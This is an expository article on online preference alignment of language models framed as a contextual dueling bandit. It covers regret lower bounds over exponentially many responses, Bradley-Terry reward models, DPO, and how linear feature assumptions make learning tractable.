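# Why language-model responses cannot be treated as separate bandit arms, and the structure that makes online preference learning possible

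## How alignment becomes a bandit problem

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that its answers suit the people who read them. The model produces two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. When this process repeats, with each new pair coming from the latest version of the model, it is called *online* preference learning.

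Researchers often use bandit theory to work out how many comparisons such a loop needs. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses between options and can learn their value only by trying them. Here, a request is the situation in which the learner chooses, and each complete answer the model could give is one option. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so a learner that had to try them one by one would never finish. The theory is therefore useful only if the answers are related in a way that lets feedback on one provide information about others.

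### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, more commonly splits "learning" into "learn" and "-ing" than keeps it whole (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it. The vocabulary size, $V$, is about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.

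Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The system draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a maximum length $L$. The finished sequence is the response, $y$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

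where $m$ is the length of the response and $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 at the moment of drawing has probability 0.09. A model that only ever predicts one token at a time therefore still defines a probability for every complete response. The literature calls $\pi$ a policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

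### Bandits

The name comes from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit". A multi-armed bandit has several levers, each with its own unknown average payout.

Suppose an office assistant orders lunch for the same colleague every working day from one of five cafés, and the colleague scores each lunch out of ten. The cafés are the arms. Scores vary from day to day even for the same café, so one low score is weak evidence that a café is bad. Each day, the assistant sees a score only for the café that got the order. The assistant has to use some lunches to learn about the cafés (exploration) and wants to order the rest from the best one (exploitation).

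Regret measures how far the assistant's choices fall short of always ordering from the best café. If the best café averages 8 and another averages 6, each order from the second adds 2 points of regret. An assistant who placed 30 of 100 orders there, and the other 70 at the best café, has a regret of 60. The assistant can't compute this figure because the averages are unknown, but analysts use it to judge algorithms. A good algorithm's regret grows more and more slowly over time.

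If the colleague wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones, the best café depends on the weather, which the assistant checks before ordering. This is a contextual bandit, with the weather as the context, and regret is now measured against the best café for that day's weather. An assistant who keeps separate notes for hot and cold days has ten averages to learn instead of five.

In a dueling bandit, the colleague compares lunches instead of scoring them. Each day the assistant orders two lunches, the colleague tastes both and says which was better, and that noisy binary answer is the only feedback. The day's regret is the average shortfall of the two lunches against the best available. It is zero only when both come from the best café, but the assistant learns nothing from comparing that café with itself.

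### Prompts, responses and annotators

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat alignment as a contextual dueling bandit problem, a setup they trace to Yue and colleagues (2012) and Dudík and colleagues (2015). Alignment matches this setup almost term for term.

| Bandit term | Lunch | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The day's weather | The prompt $x$ |
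| Arm | A café | A complete response $y$ |
| Learner | The assistant | The language model, plus any estimate of reward that the training system keeps |
| Duel | Two lunches on one day | Two responses to one prompt |
| Feedback | Which lunch the colleague preferred | Which response the annotator preferred |

Alignment differs from the café example in scale. The example has five cafés and two kinds of weather, all of which recur every week. In alignment, a prompt may never recur in the same words, and the arms are the possible responses, which are too numerous to list.

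Bandit theory is useful for alignment only if the learner chooses what people compare. Much alignment work trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected earlier, so the learner has no such choice.

### The reward behind the comparisons

To get from comparisons to a notion of the best response, almost everyone assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

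$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues describe one way to derive the formula, in which the annotator perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probabilities of these choices follow the sigmoid formula.

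Since only differences matter, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and comparisons can never reveal the absolute level. A more serious restriction is that a single number per response can't represent preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Liu and colleagues start from a more general target that allows for this, a policy that on average beats or ties with every other policy. Under Bradley-Terry that target reduces to the policy with the highest expected reward, and the regret of round $t$ becomes

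$$R_t = r(x_t, y_t^{*}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x_t,y_t) + r(x_t,y_t')\big),$$

where $y_t^{*}$ is the best response to that round's prompt $x_t$, and $y_t$ and $y_t'$ are the two that the learner showed.

**Training a reward model.** The usual procedure, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the finished text into one score, $\hat r(x,y)$. For each comparison between a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, training reduces the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$. This is maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, which means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores.

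Left to itself, that last step goes wrong. The scores are estimates, least reliable on text unlike anything the annotators compared, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that optimising a reward model without any restraint makes the language model's text less coherent. The standard remedy is to maximise a penalised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

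Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model from which alignment started. In practice, the learned score $\hat r$ replaces $r$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common since attention moved to reasoning models, whose rewards often come from checking an answer rather than from human preferences. They remain the normal assumption in preference learning.

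The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy tilts the base model's probabilities towards responses with higher reward. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The definition of regret uses a slightly different target, the single best response. The tilted policy only makes that response more likely, but the gap between the two targets closes as $\beta$ shrinks.

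The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one by summing over every possible response. Even if the reward function were known perfectly, computing $Z(x)$ by listing every response would take too much computing time, regardless of how many comparisons people have supplied.

**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets round both the separate reward model and the sum. Rearranging the solution above, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that the language model can minimise directly on the comparisons:

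$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset. An online version draws fresh pairs of responses from the current model, has someone compare them, and applies the same loss.

### Low regret or few labels

"Learning well" can mean different things in a bandit, and Liu and colleagues tie the difference to who is reading the responses.

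A company that improves a chatbot while customers use it cares about every response it shows, because each one affects a customer. The right measure is therefore cumulative regret, the sum of $R_t$ over all rounds. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Liu and colleagues point out that both answers still have to be good.

With paid annotators, the goal becomes finding a good policy with as few labels as possible, because labels are expensive. Bandit researchers call this best-arm identification. Nobody relies on the responses annotators read, so a terrible response does no harm if the comparison is informative. Similarly, if an office holds a tasting before signing a year's contract with one café, a bad sandwich wastes only its price. Lambert gives 33,000 as the number of prompts used to train the reward model of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT.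 A vocabulary like Llama 3's allows more one-token responses than that.

An algorithm can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier study by Dwaracherla and colleagues for taking an algorithm designed for low cumulative regret and judging it on average performance, as one would for paid labelling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects some theoretical results that bound regret and others that bound the number of comparisons needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. It helps to check which kind a theorem is before comparing it with another.

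### Why the whole response counts as one action

A model chooses each token separately, so treating the finished response as a single action is a modelling decision. The main reason for it is that annotators compare complete texts, so feedback arrives only once the response is finished. Ahmadian and colleagues stress that intermediate tokens have no true reward, and that this is visible in practice even when the problem is formulated token by token. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind much early work on learning from human feedback), the reward model's score is assigned to the end token, and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty.

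The other reason for the bandit view is that the learner already knows how its actions change the situation. A robot that pushes a box has to learn how boxes move, but when a model emits a token, the new situation is the old text plus that token. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this the main appeal of the bandit view, since a learner with no unknown dynamics to explore can use simpler methods. The view fits well for a single answer to a single prompt, but the argument is weaker for systems that browse the web or run code in the middle of a task, because some of the text then comes from outside and the model can't predict it. Lambert expects some of the older methods for multi-step decisions to become relevant again for these systems.

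Several widely used training methods use this framing, though they are not textbook bandit algorithms. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, samples $k$ responses to a prompt, scores each one as a whole, and subtracts from each score the average of the other $k-1$. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the first has an advantage of about 0.53 and the last has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, RLOO outperformed both PPO and DPO. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, also compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. It divides the result by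 the spread of the group's scores and gives every token in a response the same credit, though Lambert notes that its standard implementations still compute some other terms token by token.

In both methods, all responses share the weights of one network instead of having separate rows in a table. A training step that favours one response therefore shifts the probabilities of countless others, including many that nobody has sampled. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the success of such simple updates to starting from a pretrained model, which already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, even though the conceivable search space is enormous.

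## How many responses there are, and what each one costs a bandit

If every complete response is an arm, counting the arms is simple. A response of exactly $L$ tokens takes $L$ choices from a vocabulary of $V$, so there are $V^L$ such responses. If shorter responses count as well, the total is

$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^L = \frac{V^{L+1}-V}{V-1}.$$

A toy model whose vocabulary is the ten digits and whose responses are at most three digits long has 10 responses of one digit, 100 of two and 1,000 of three, or 1,110 in all. The longest responses make up most of the total, and with a larger vocabulary they make up nearly all of it, so $V^L$ is a good enough count.

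A more realistic case is a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. There are then $50{,}000^{20}$ possible responses, or about $10^{94}$, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Each additional token multiplies the number of responses by 50,000.

### Leaving out the gibberish

Almost all of these strings are nonsense. Excluding them makes the base of the exponential much smaller, but the count still grows exponentially with length. If only three tokens make sense at each position, a response of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, still has $3^{100}$ possible versions, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

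Three is a guess, but a reasonable one. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that chose evenly between four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. Uneven choices count for less, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give a branching factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how uncertain the choice is.

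On a story-writing task, one publicly released series of models had a branching factor of 4.05 before any fine-tuning, 2.35 after training on example answers, and about 2.17 after preference training with DPO or PPO. At 2.17, a story of 100 tokens has about $4 \times 10^{33}$ effective versions. On science exam questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a lower branching factor of 1.28 under sampling settings that favour likely tokens, which gives about $5 \times 10^{10}$ effective versions of a 100-token answer. If the same average held over 1,000 tokens, the number would be about $10^{107}$.

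Many of these versions differ only in wording, and a reader would rate them almost the same. A learner that treats each response as a separate arm can't use that fact.

### Trying every arm

Suppose a learner has tried all of the toy model's 1,000 three-digit responses except 407. Its records are the same whether annotators would love 407 or hate it, so no rule applied to those records can make the right choice in both cases. If the learner assumes no connection between responses, it has to try each one, and most of them many times because feedback is noisy.

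The standard algorithm UCB1 (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") shows what this involves. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets it out, the learner tries each arm once. From then on, it picks the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar r(y) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(y)}},$$

where $\bar r(y)$ is the average score of response $y$ so far, $n(y)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The square root is an exploration bonus. It is large for a response with few tries and shrinks as the tries accumulate. The learner therefore picks a response either because it has scored well or because little is known about it.

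Suppose annotators give a thumbs-up (1) or a thumbs-down (0). Response 407 gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time and every other response gets one 50% of the time. The learner has a million rounds.

The bandit tries each response once in the first 1,000 rounds. About 500 responses then have an average of 1, and the rest have an average of 0. Response 407 is probably in the better group, along with about 500 others that were merely lucky. The bonus added to each average is 5.26 after one try and 3.72 after two. Even a response with two thumbs-up out of two has a total of only 4.72, less than the 5.26 of a response that failed its only try, so every response gets a second try before any gets a third.

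The learner keeps trying a bad response until its bonus has shrunk to about 0.2, the gap between 407 and the others. Ignoring random variation in the averages, that takes about 630 tries for each of the 999 bad responses. The learner uses roughly 630,000 of its million rounds on them, so its regret averages about 0.13 per round.

### The lower bound for any algorithm

Better algorithms need fewer tries than UCB1, but there is a limit to how much they can improve. The textbook proves that for any algorithm, some assignment of rewards to $K$ arms makes the expected regret over $T$ rounds at least a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$. This bound is meaningful when $T$ is at least $K$. With fewer rounds than arms, the learner can't try every arm once, and regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

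In the proof, each of the $K$ arms acts like a coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. All the coins are fair except one, which lands heads with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The learner doesn't know which coin that is.

Telling the biased coin from a fair one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips, whatever rule the learner uses, so halving the bias quadruples the number of flips. But $T$ flips spread over $K$ coins average only $T/K$ per coin. If all the coins were fair, at least two-thirds of them would be flipped at most $3T/K$ times in expectation. When $3T/K$ is well below $1/\varepsilon^2$, making one of these coins the biased one barely changes what the learner sees. In that case, if the biased coin is chosen at random, the learner picks a wrong coin with probability at least 1/12 in every round. Each mistake adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the regret, so total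 regret is at least $\varepsilon T/24$.

It remains to choose the bias. A large bias makes each mistake expensive but is easy to detect, while a tiny one is undetectable but hardly matters. The worst case for the learner is the largest bias that $T/K$ flips can't reveal, which is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Losing that much in a constant share of $T$ rounds gives

$$T \times \sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}.$$

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the same argument briefly. Some arm gets fewer than its share of the pulls, which is too few to distinguish an average reward of 1/2 from one of $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$.

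Problems with large gaps between arms are easier than the worst case. On those, the regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of $T$. But the bound is a sum with one term for every bad arm, each proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is that arm's shortfall from the best arm. A similar sum appears in a lower bound that holds, once $T$ is large enough, for every algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems. Larger gaps therefore reduce the regret from each bad arm, but the total still grows with the number of arms.

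### The bound for token sequences

A language model builds its response one token at a time, so a learner could also search one token at a time, but only if the start of a response indicates how good the whole response is. In that case, the learner could discover that responses starting with 4 are good, then that 40 is a good start, and so reach 407 in 30 steps instead of 1,000.

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, study a learner that picks tokens in order and sees one noisy score when the sequence is complete. Their Proposition 4.1 covers the case in which the prompt stays the same in every round and the rewards have no useful structure. It puts the worst-case regret of any algorithm at no less than the order of

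$$\min\big(\sqrt{V^L\,T},\; T\big).$$

The proof gives each complete sequence an independent reward distribution, so a high score for 407 is no evidence about 408 or 40, and choosing a response token by token gives no advantage. Each sequence is an arm in an ordinary bandit, so the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound applies with $K$ of order $V^L$.

The count in the proof is lower, roughly $(V-1)^{L-1}$, because the vocabulary includes the end token and the last position is reserved for it. For 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, this lowers the number of arms from about $10^{94}$ to about $10^{89}$. Later in the paper, Shin and colleagues add an assumption that connects sequences and makes token-by-token learning possible.

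To convert the bound into a number of labels, divide it by $T$. Average regret per round is then of order $\sqrt{V^L/T}$ once $T$ exceeds $V^L$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and constants dropped, getting this below 0.1 requires

$$T > 100 \times V^L.$$

The table applies this rule to the examples above, treating each effective number of versions as a number of arms.

| Responses | Number of arms | Rounds for average regret below 0.1 |
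|---|---|---|
| Three digits | $10^3$ | $10^5$ |
| Exam answers, 100 tokens, branching factor 1.28 | $5 \times 10^{10}$ | $5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Stories, 100 tokens, branching factor 2.17 | $4 \times 10^{33}$ | $4 \times 10^{35}$ |
| Three plausible tokens at each of 100 positions | $5 \times 10^{47}$ | $5 \times 10^{49}$ |
| Any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | $10^{94}$ | $10^{96}$ |

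Collecting a billion labels a second since the Big Bang would yield about $4 \times 10^{26}$ labels, enough for only the first two rows. By the same rule, one label for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would be enough for 330 arms.

### Duels and new prompts

Having the annotator compare two responses at a time, instead of scoring single responses, doesn't make the problem smaller. There are $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 499,500 for the toy model and more than $10^{187}$ for the 20-token responses. If preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the result for one pair may not follow from the results for any others, so a learner with no further assumptions has to learn about individual pairs.

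The Bradley-Terry model removes that difficulty, because $K$ rewards determine the odds for every pair, but the learner still doesn't know those $K$ rewards. Each duel shows two responses, so pairing can at most halve the number of rounds needed to show every toy response once, from 1,000 single scores to 500 duels. After that, the learner has to repeat close duels many times, because a response whose reward is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins only 55% of the time.

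New prompts make things worse, because a learner without shared structure has to start again for each. With $M$ prompts that recur equally often, each prompt gets $T/M$ rounds. Adding up the regret over all of them gives

$$M \times \sqrt{K\,T/M} = \sqrt{MKT},$$

as if there were $M$ times as many arms. A thousand prompts would raise the toy model's requirement from $10^5$ labels to $10^8$.

If no prompt ever recurs, the learner gets one attempt at each and has no relevant experience to draw on, so its millionth response is no better informed than its first. Shin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that without structure, a learner facing changing prompts can learn nothing. They fix the prompt in Proposition 4.1 to make learning possible.

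### Feedback, computation and memory

The exponential number of responses can affect a learning system through feedback, computation or memory.

*Feedback* is the number of labels the learner needs before its choices are good. All the lower bounds above are on this number. They hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because computation can't replace information about what the annotators prefer.

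*Computation* is the work of deciding what to show next. In every round, UCB1 adds each arm's average and bonus and picks the arm with the largest total. Doing this directly requires comparing $K$ numbers, which is instant for 1,000 arms and impossible for $10^{94}$.

*Memory* is the space the learner needs for its records. UCB1 stores an average and a count for each arm, which comes to 2,000 numbers for the toy model. For the 20-token responses, it would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

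A learner can need little feedback and memory but still need a lot of computation. For example, a learner with a perfect reward function would need no more feedback, and storing the function might take little memory. But unless the function's form offered a shortcut, the learner would still have to go through all $V^L$ responses to find the best one. $Z(x)$ is so hard to compute for the same reason.

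A programmer could avoid most of UCB1's computation and memory use. UCB1 treats all untried responses alike, so the program can store records only for the responses it has tried and pick any other when it needs a new one. Computation and memory then depend only on the number of rounds so far, not on $K$, but the shortage of feedback remains.

Once a learner begins to generalise, it can no longer pick an untried response at random and treat it as the most promising. Its reward model gives each untried response its own estimated score, so it has to search for the highest one. An assumption that reduces the amount of feedback needed can therefore create a hard computational problem that the unstructured learner never had.

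### Where the bound stops applying

The worst case has a single best response, while many requests have plenty of good answers. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, cite code generation and mathematics as examples. They show that if $A$ of the $K$ arms are equally good and all the others are worse, the best achievable worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

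$$\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\,\sqrt{T}.$$

When $A$ is a small share of $K$, this is close to $\sqrt{KT/A}$, so the problem is about as hard as a bandit with $K/A$ arms. The algorithm that achieves this draws a random subset of the arms, leaving out most of them, and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on that subset. The subset must be large enough to almost certainly include a best arm. If 100 of the toy model's 1,000 responses were tied for best and there were a million rounds, a subset of 138 would be large enough.

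This helps only if good responses are a large enough share of the total. If $10^{40}$ of the $10^{94}$ possible responses were equally good, the effective number of arms would still be $10^{54}$. The learner also needs a rough idea of $A$ in advance. Ji and colleagues prove that an algorithm tuned for many best arms must do substantially worse than necessary when there are far fewer.

Another option is to lower the target. The textbook describes a form of regret that ignores, say, the best 1% of arms and compares the learner with the best of the rest. The effective number of arms is then 100, regardless of the actual number. The 1% can be measured under any distribution over arms, and a language model's own output distribution is an obvious choice, because samples from a pretrained model are often good answers, while random strings of tokens almost never are. This is a large part of why ordinary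 preference training works, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines how much depends on the base model.

The bound's most important limit is that it allows any assignment of rewards to responses, including one in which changing a comma turns the best answer into the worst. No algorithm could learn such rewards efficiently, and a neural network would do no better than UCB1. Human preferences are far more regular, but UCB1 with a separate record for each response can't use that regularity, so it has to try every response even when the pattern is obvious.

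A neural reward model shares its weights across responses and prompts instead of keeping separate records, so the exponential bound doesn't imply that it needs $10^{96}$ labels. The number it needs depends on how the rewards of different responses are related and whether the model can represent that relation.

The textbook distinguishes assumptions by how far they let a learner generalise. If similar arms have similar rewards, the learner can use a label on one response to learn only about close neighbours, so it still has to sample every neighbourhood. If rewards are linear in known features, the learner can also learn about responses that look nothing like the labelled one, and the regret bound can depend on the number of features instead of the number of responses.

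## Linear rewards: estimating a vector instead of every response

Suppose that a fixed function $\phi$ turns any prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. In practice these numbers usually come from inside a neural network that has read the text. The linear assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,y).$$

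The learner can compute $\phi(x,y)$ for any text it likes. It doesn't know the weights $\theta$, which are the same for every prompt and every response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top} u\big), \qquad u = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y').$$

Each comparison is therefore a noisy measurement of $\theta$ along $u$, the direction in which the two feature vectors differ. It also gives information about every other pair whose features differ in a similar direction, including pairs of responses to prompts the learner has never seen. With 512 features, the learner has to estimate 512 unknown weights instead of $10^{94}$ separate rewards for the 20-token responses.

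### Predicting a response that nobody has seen

A feature map could describe each response to the prompt "How do I descale a kettle?" with just two numbers, the count of useful steps and the count of lines of small talk. A real network's features rarely have such clear meanings, but the method doesn't require this.

| Response | Useful steps | Lines of small talk | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|
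| A | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| B | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| C | 1 | 3 | (1, 3) |
| D | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

Annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but they never see D. A beats B 73 times, and B beats C 73 times.

A win rate of 73% corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A and B differ only by one useful step, so a useful step adds about 1 to the reward. B and C differ by two lines of small talk, so each line lowers the reward by about 0.5. The fitted vector is $\hat\theta = (1, -0.5)$, which gives A a reward of 1.5, B 0.5, C −0.5 and D 2. By this estimate, D is the best of the four and should beat A 62% of the time. UCB1, which keeps a separate record for each response, would have no information about D after these 200 comparisons.

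The prediction depends on which responses are compared. If annotators had compared A with B all 200 times, the learner couldn't estimate the effect of small talk and so couldn't rank D against A. The prediction also depends on the linear assumption. People might find an answer with no small talk abrupt, so that the first line helps and later lines hurt. Comparing A, B and C couldn't show this, because each of them has at least one line of small talk.

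### An optimistic algorithm, step by step

In *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan (2020) analyse their Maximum-Informative-Pair algorithm, which uses this structure to decide what annotators should compare. It starts with random duels until the feature differences cover all $d$ directions, then repeats the same steps in every round.

**The logistic fit.** Let $u_s$ be the feature difference in round $s$, and let $o_s$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The learner finds the $\hat\theta$ that solves

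$$\sum_{s<t} \big(o_s - \sigma(\hat\theta^{\top}u_s)\big)\,u_s = 0.$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation, as in training a reward model. The solution is the linear reward whose predicted wins best match the observed wins.

**The matrix of feature differences.** The learner also keeps a $d \times d$ matrix,

$$G_t = \sum_{s<t} u_s u_s^{\top},$$

which records how thoroughly past duels have tested each direction. In the kettle example, the differences are $(1,0)$ in 100 duels and $(0,-2)$ in the other 100. The matrix has 100 and 400 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second entry is larger because B and C are two lines apart and the matrix squares the difference.

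**The confidence ellipsoid.** The true vector probably lies near the estimate, and the matrix determines how near in each direction. The ellipsoid contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}G_t\,(\theta-\hat\theta)} \;\le\; \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{1}{2\kappa}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2t}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ellipsoid contains the true $\theta$ in every round after the starting duels. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. In the kettle example, the ellipsoid is an ellipse twice as wide in the useful-steps direction as in the small-talk direction.

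**The exploration bonus.** For a pair with feature difference $u$, the estimated lead of the first response is $\hat\theta^{\top}u$. The most that any vector in the ellipsoid can add to it is

$$\rho_t\,\|u\|_{G_t^{-1}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad \|u\|_{G_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{u^{\top}G_t^{-1}u}.$$

This is the bonus, and the estimated lead plus the bonus is the optimistic lead. We call $\|u\|_{G_t^{-1}}$ the width of the pair. The width of A and B is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and the width of A and D is $\sqrt{1/400} = 0.05$. The learner is more certain about A against D, which nobody has compared, than about A against B, which annotators have compared 100 times. This bonus depends on how well past duels have tested the direction in which two responses differ, whereas UCB1's bonus depends on how often the learner has tried a response.

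To choose two responses, the learner first keeps every response whose optimistic lead over each of the others is positive. It then shows the pair with the largest width. Suppose $\rho_t$ is 12. A trails D by 0.5, but the bonus is 0.6, so A might still be better and the learner keeps it. B trails D by 1.5 and C trails D by 2.5, which is more than their bonuses of 1.34 and 2.16, so the learner drops both and shows A and D.

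The learner includes the annotator's choice in the next logistic fit and adds $uu^{\top}$ to the matrix. If the estimates and $\rho_t$ stay fixed, the bonus falls below 0.5 after about 176 duels between A and D. The learner then eliminates A as well and shows D against itself, with no further regret.

Duels between B and C would settle the question faster, in 44 rounds instead of 176. A and D differ only in small talk, and a duel between B and C gives four times as much information about small talk. But B and C are poor responses, so the regret would be 2 per round and 88 in total, compared with 0.25 per round and 44 in total for A against D. A company with real users would prefer the 176 duels between A and D, and one that pays annotators by the label would prefer the 44 between B and C.

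### Where the number of responses drops out

The proof starts by bounding the regret of a single round. Assume the ellipsoid contains the true $\theta$. The best response $y^*$ then always stays in, because its true lead over any other response is never negative and its optimistic lead is at least as large. A response that the learner shows has also stayed in, so its estimated shortfall from $y^*$ is at most the bonus. Its true shortfall is at most twice the bonus, since the estimate itself can be wrong by that much. Finally, the learner chose the widest pair available, so the pair it showed is at least as wide as any pair that includes $y^*$. The regret of the round is therefore at most

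$$R_t \le 2\rho_t\,\|u_t\|_{G_t^{-1}}.$$

It remains to add up the widths. A wide pair is one that differs in a poorly tested direction, and showing it tests that direction, which makes all similar pairs narrower. With only $d$ directions, the learner can't keep finding wide pairs. Saha and Gopalan's first lemma puts the sum of the widths over $T$ rounds at no more than about $\sqrt{2dT\log T}$. Multiplying by $\rho_t$, which contributes another $\sqrt d$, gives a total regret of order

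$$d\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms and the factor $1/\kappa$. The theorem also adds the cost of the starting duels, which take longer if random pairs rarely differ in some direction.

A single statement about $\theta$ covers every response at once, whereas UCB1 has to narrow a separate interval for every arm. The sum of the widths depends on the number of directions, not the number of responses, so the argument works even if the set of responses is infinite.

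The unstructured bandit is the special case in which every response has its own feature. Then $d$ equals the number of responses, and estimating the vector is no easier than estimating each response's reward separately. The linear model therefore helps only when $d$ is small.

### What $d$ squared costs

Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret falls below 0.1 when $d\sqrt{T}/T < 0.1$, or $T > 100\,d^2$. That takes about 26 million rounds for 512 features and 1.7 billion for 4,096, a common size for a language model's internal vectors. By the same rule, one label for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would be enough for about 18 features.

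Saha and Gopalan give a second algorithm, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ responses. It works in stages and keeps comparing responses until it has estimated every remaining pair accurately enough. $K$ grows exponentially with response length, but $\log K$ grows only linearly, since $\log V^L = L\log V$. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log K$ is about 216. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{dT}$ in the worst case.

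| Rounds for average regret below 0.1 | $d = 512$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, any number of responses | 26 million | 1.7 billion |
| Second algorithm, 20-token responses | 11 million | 89 million |
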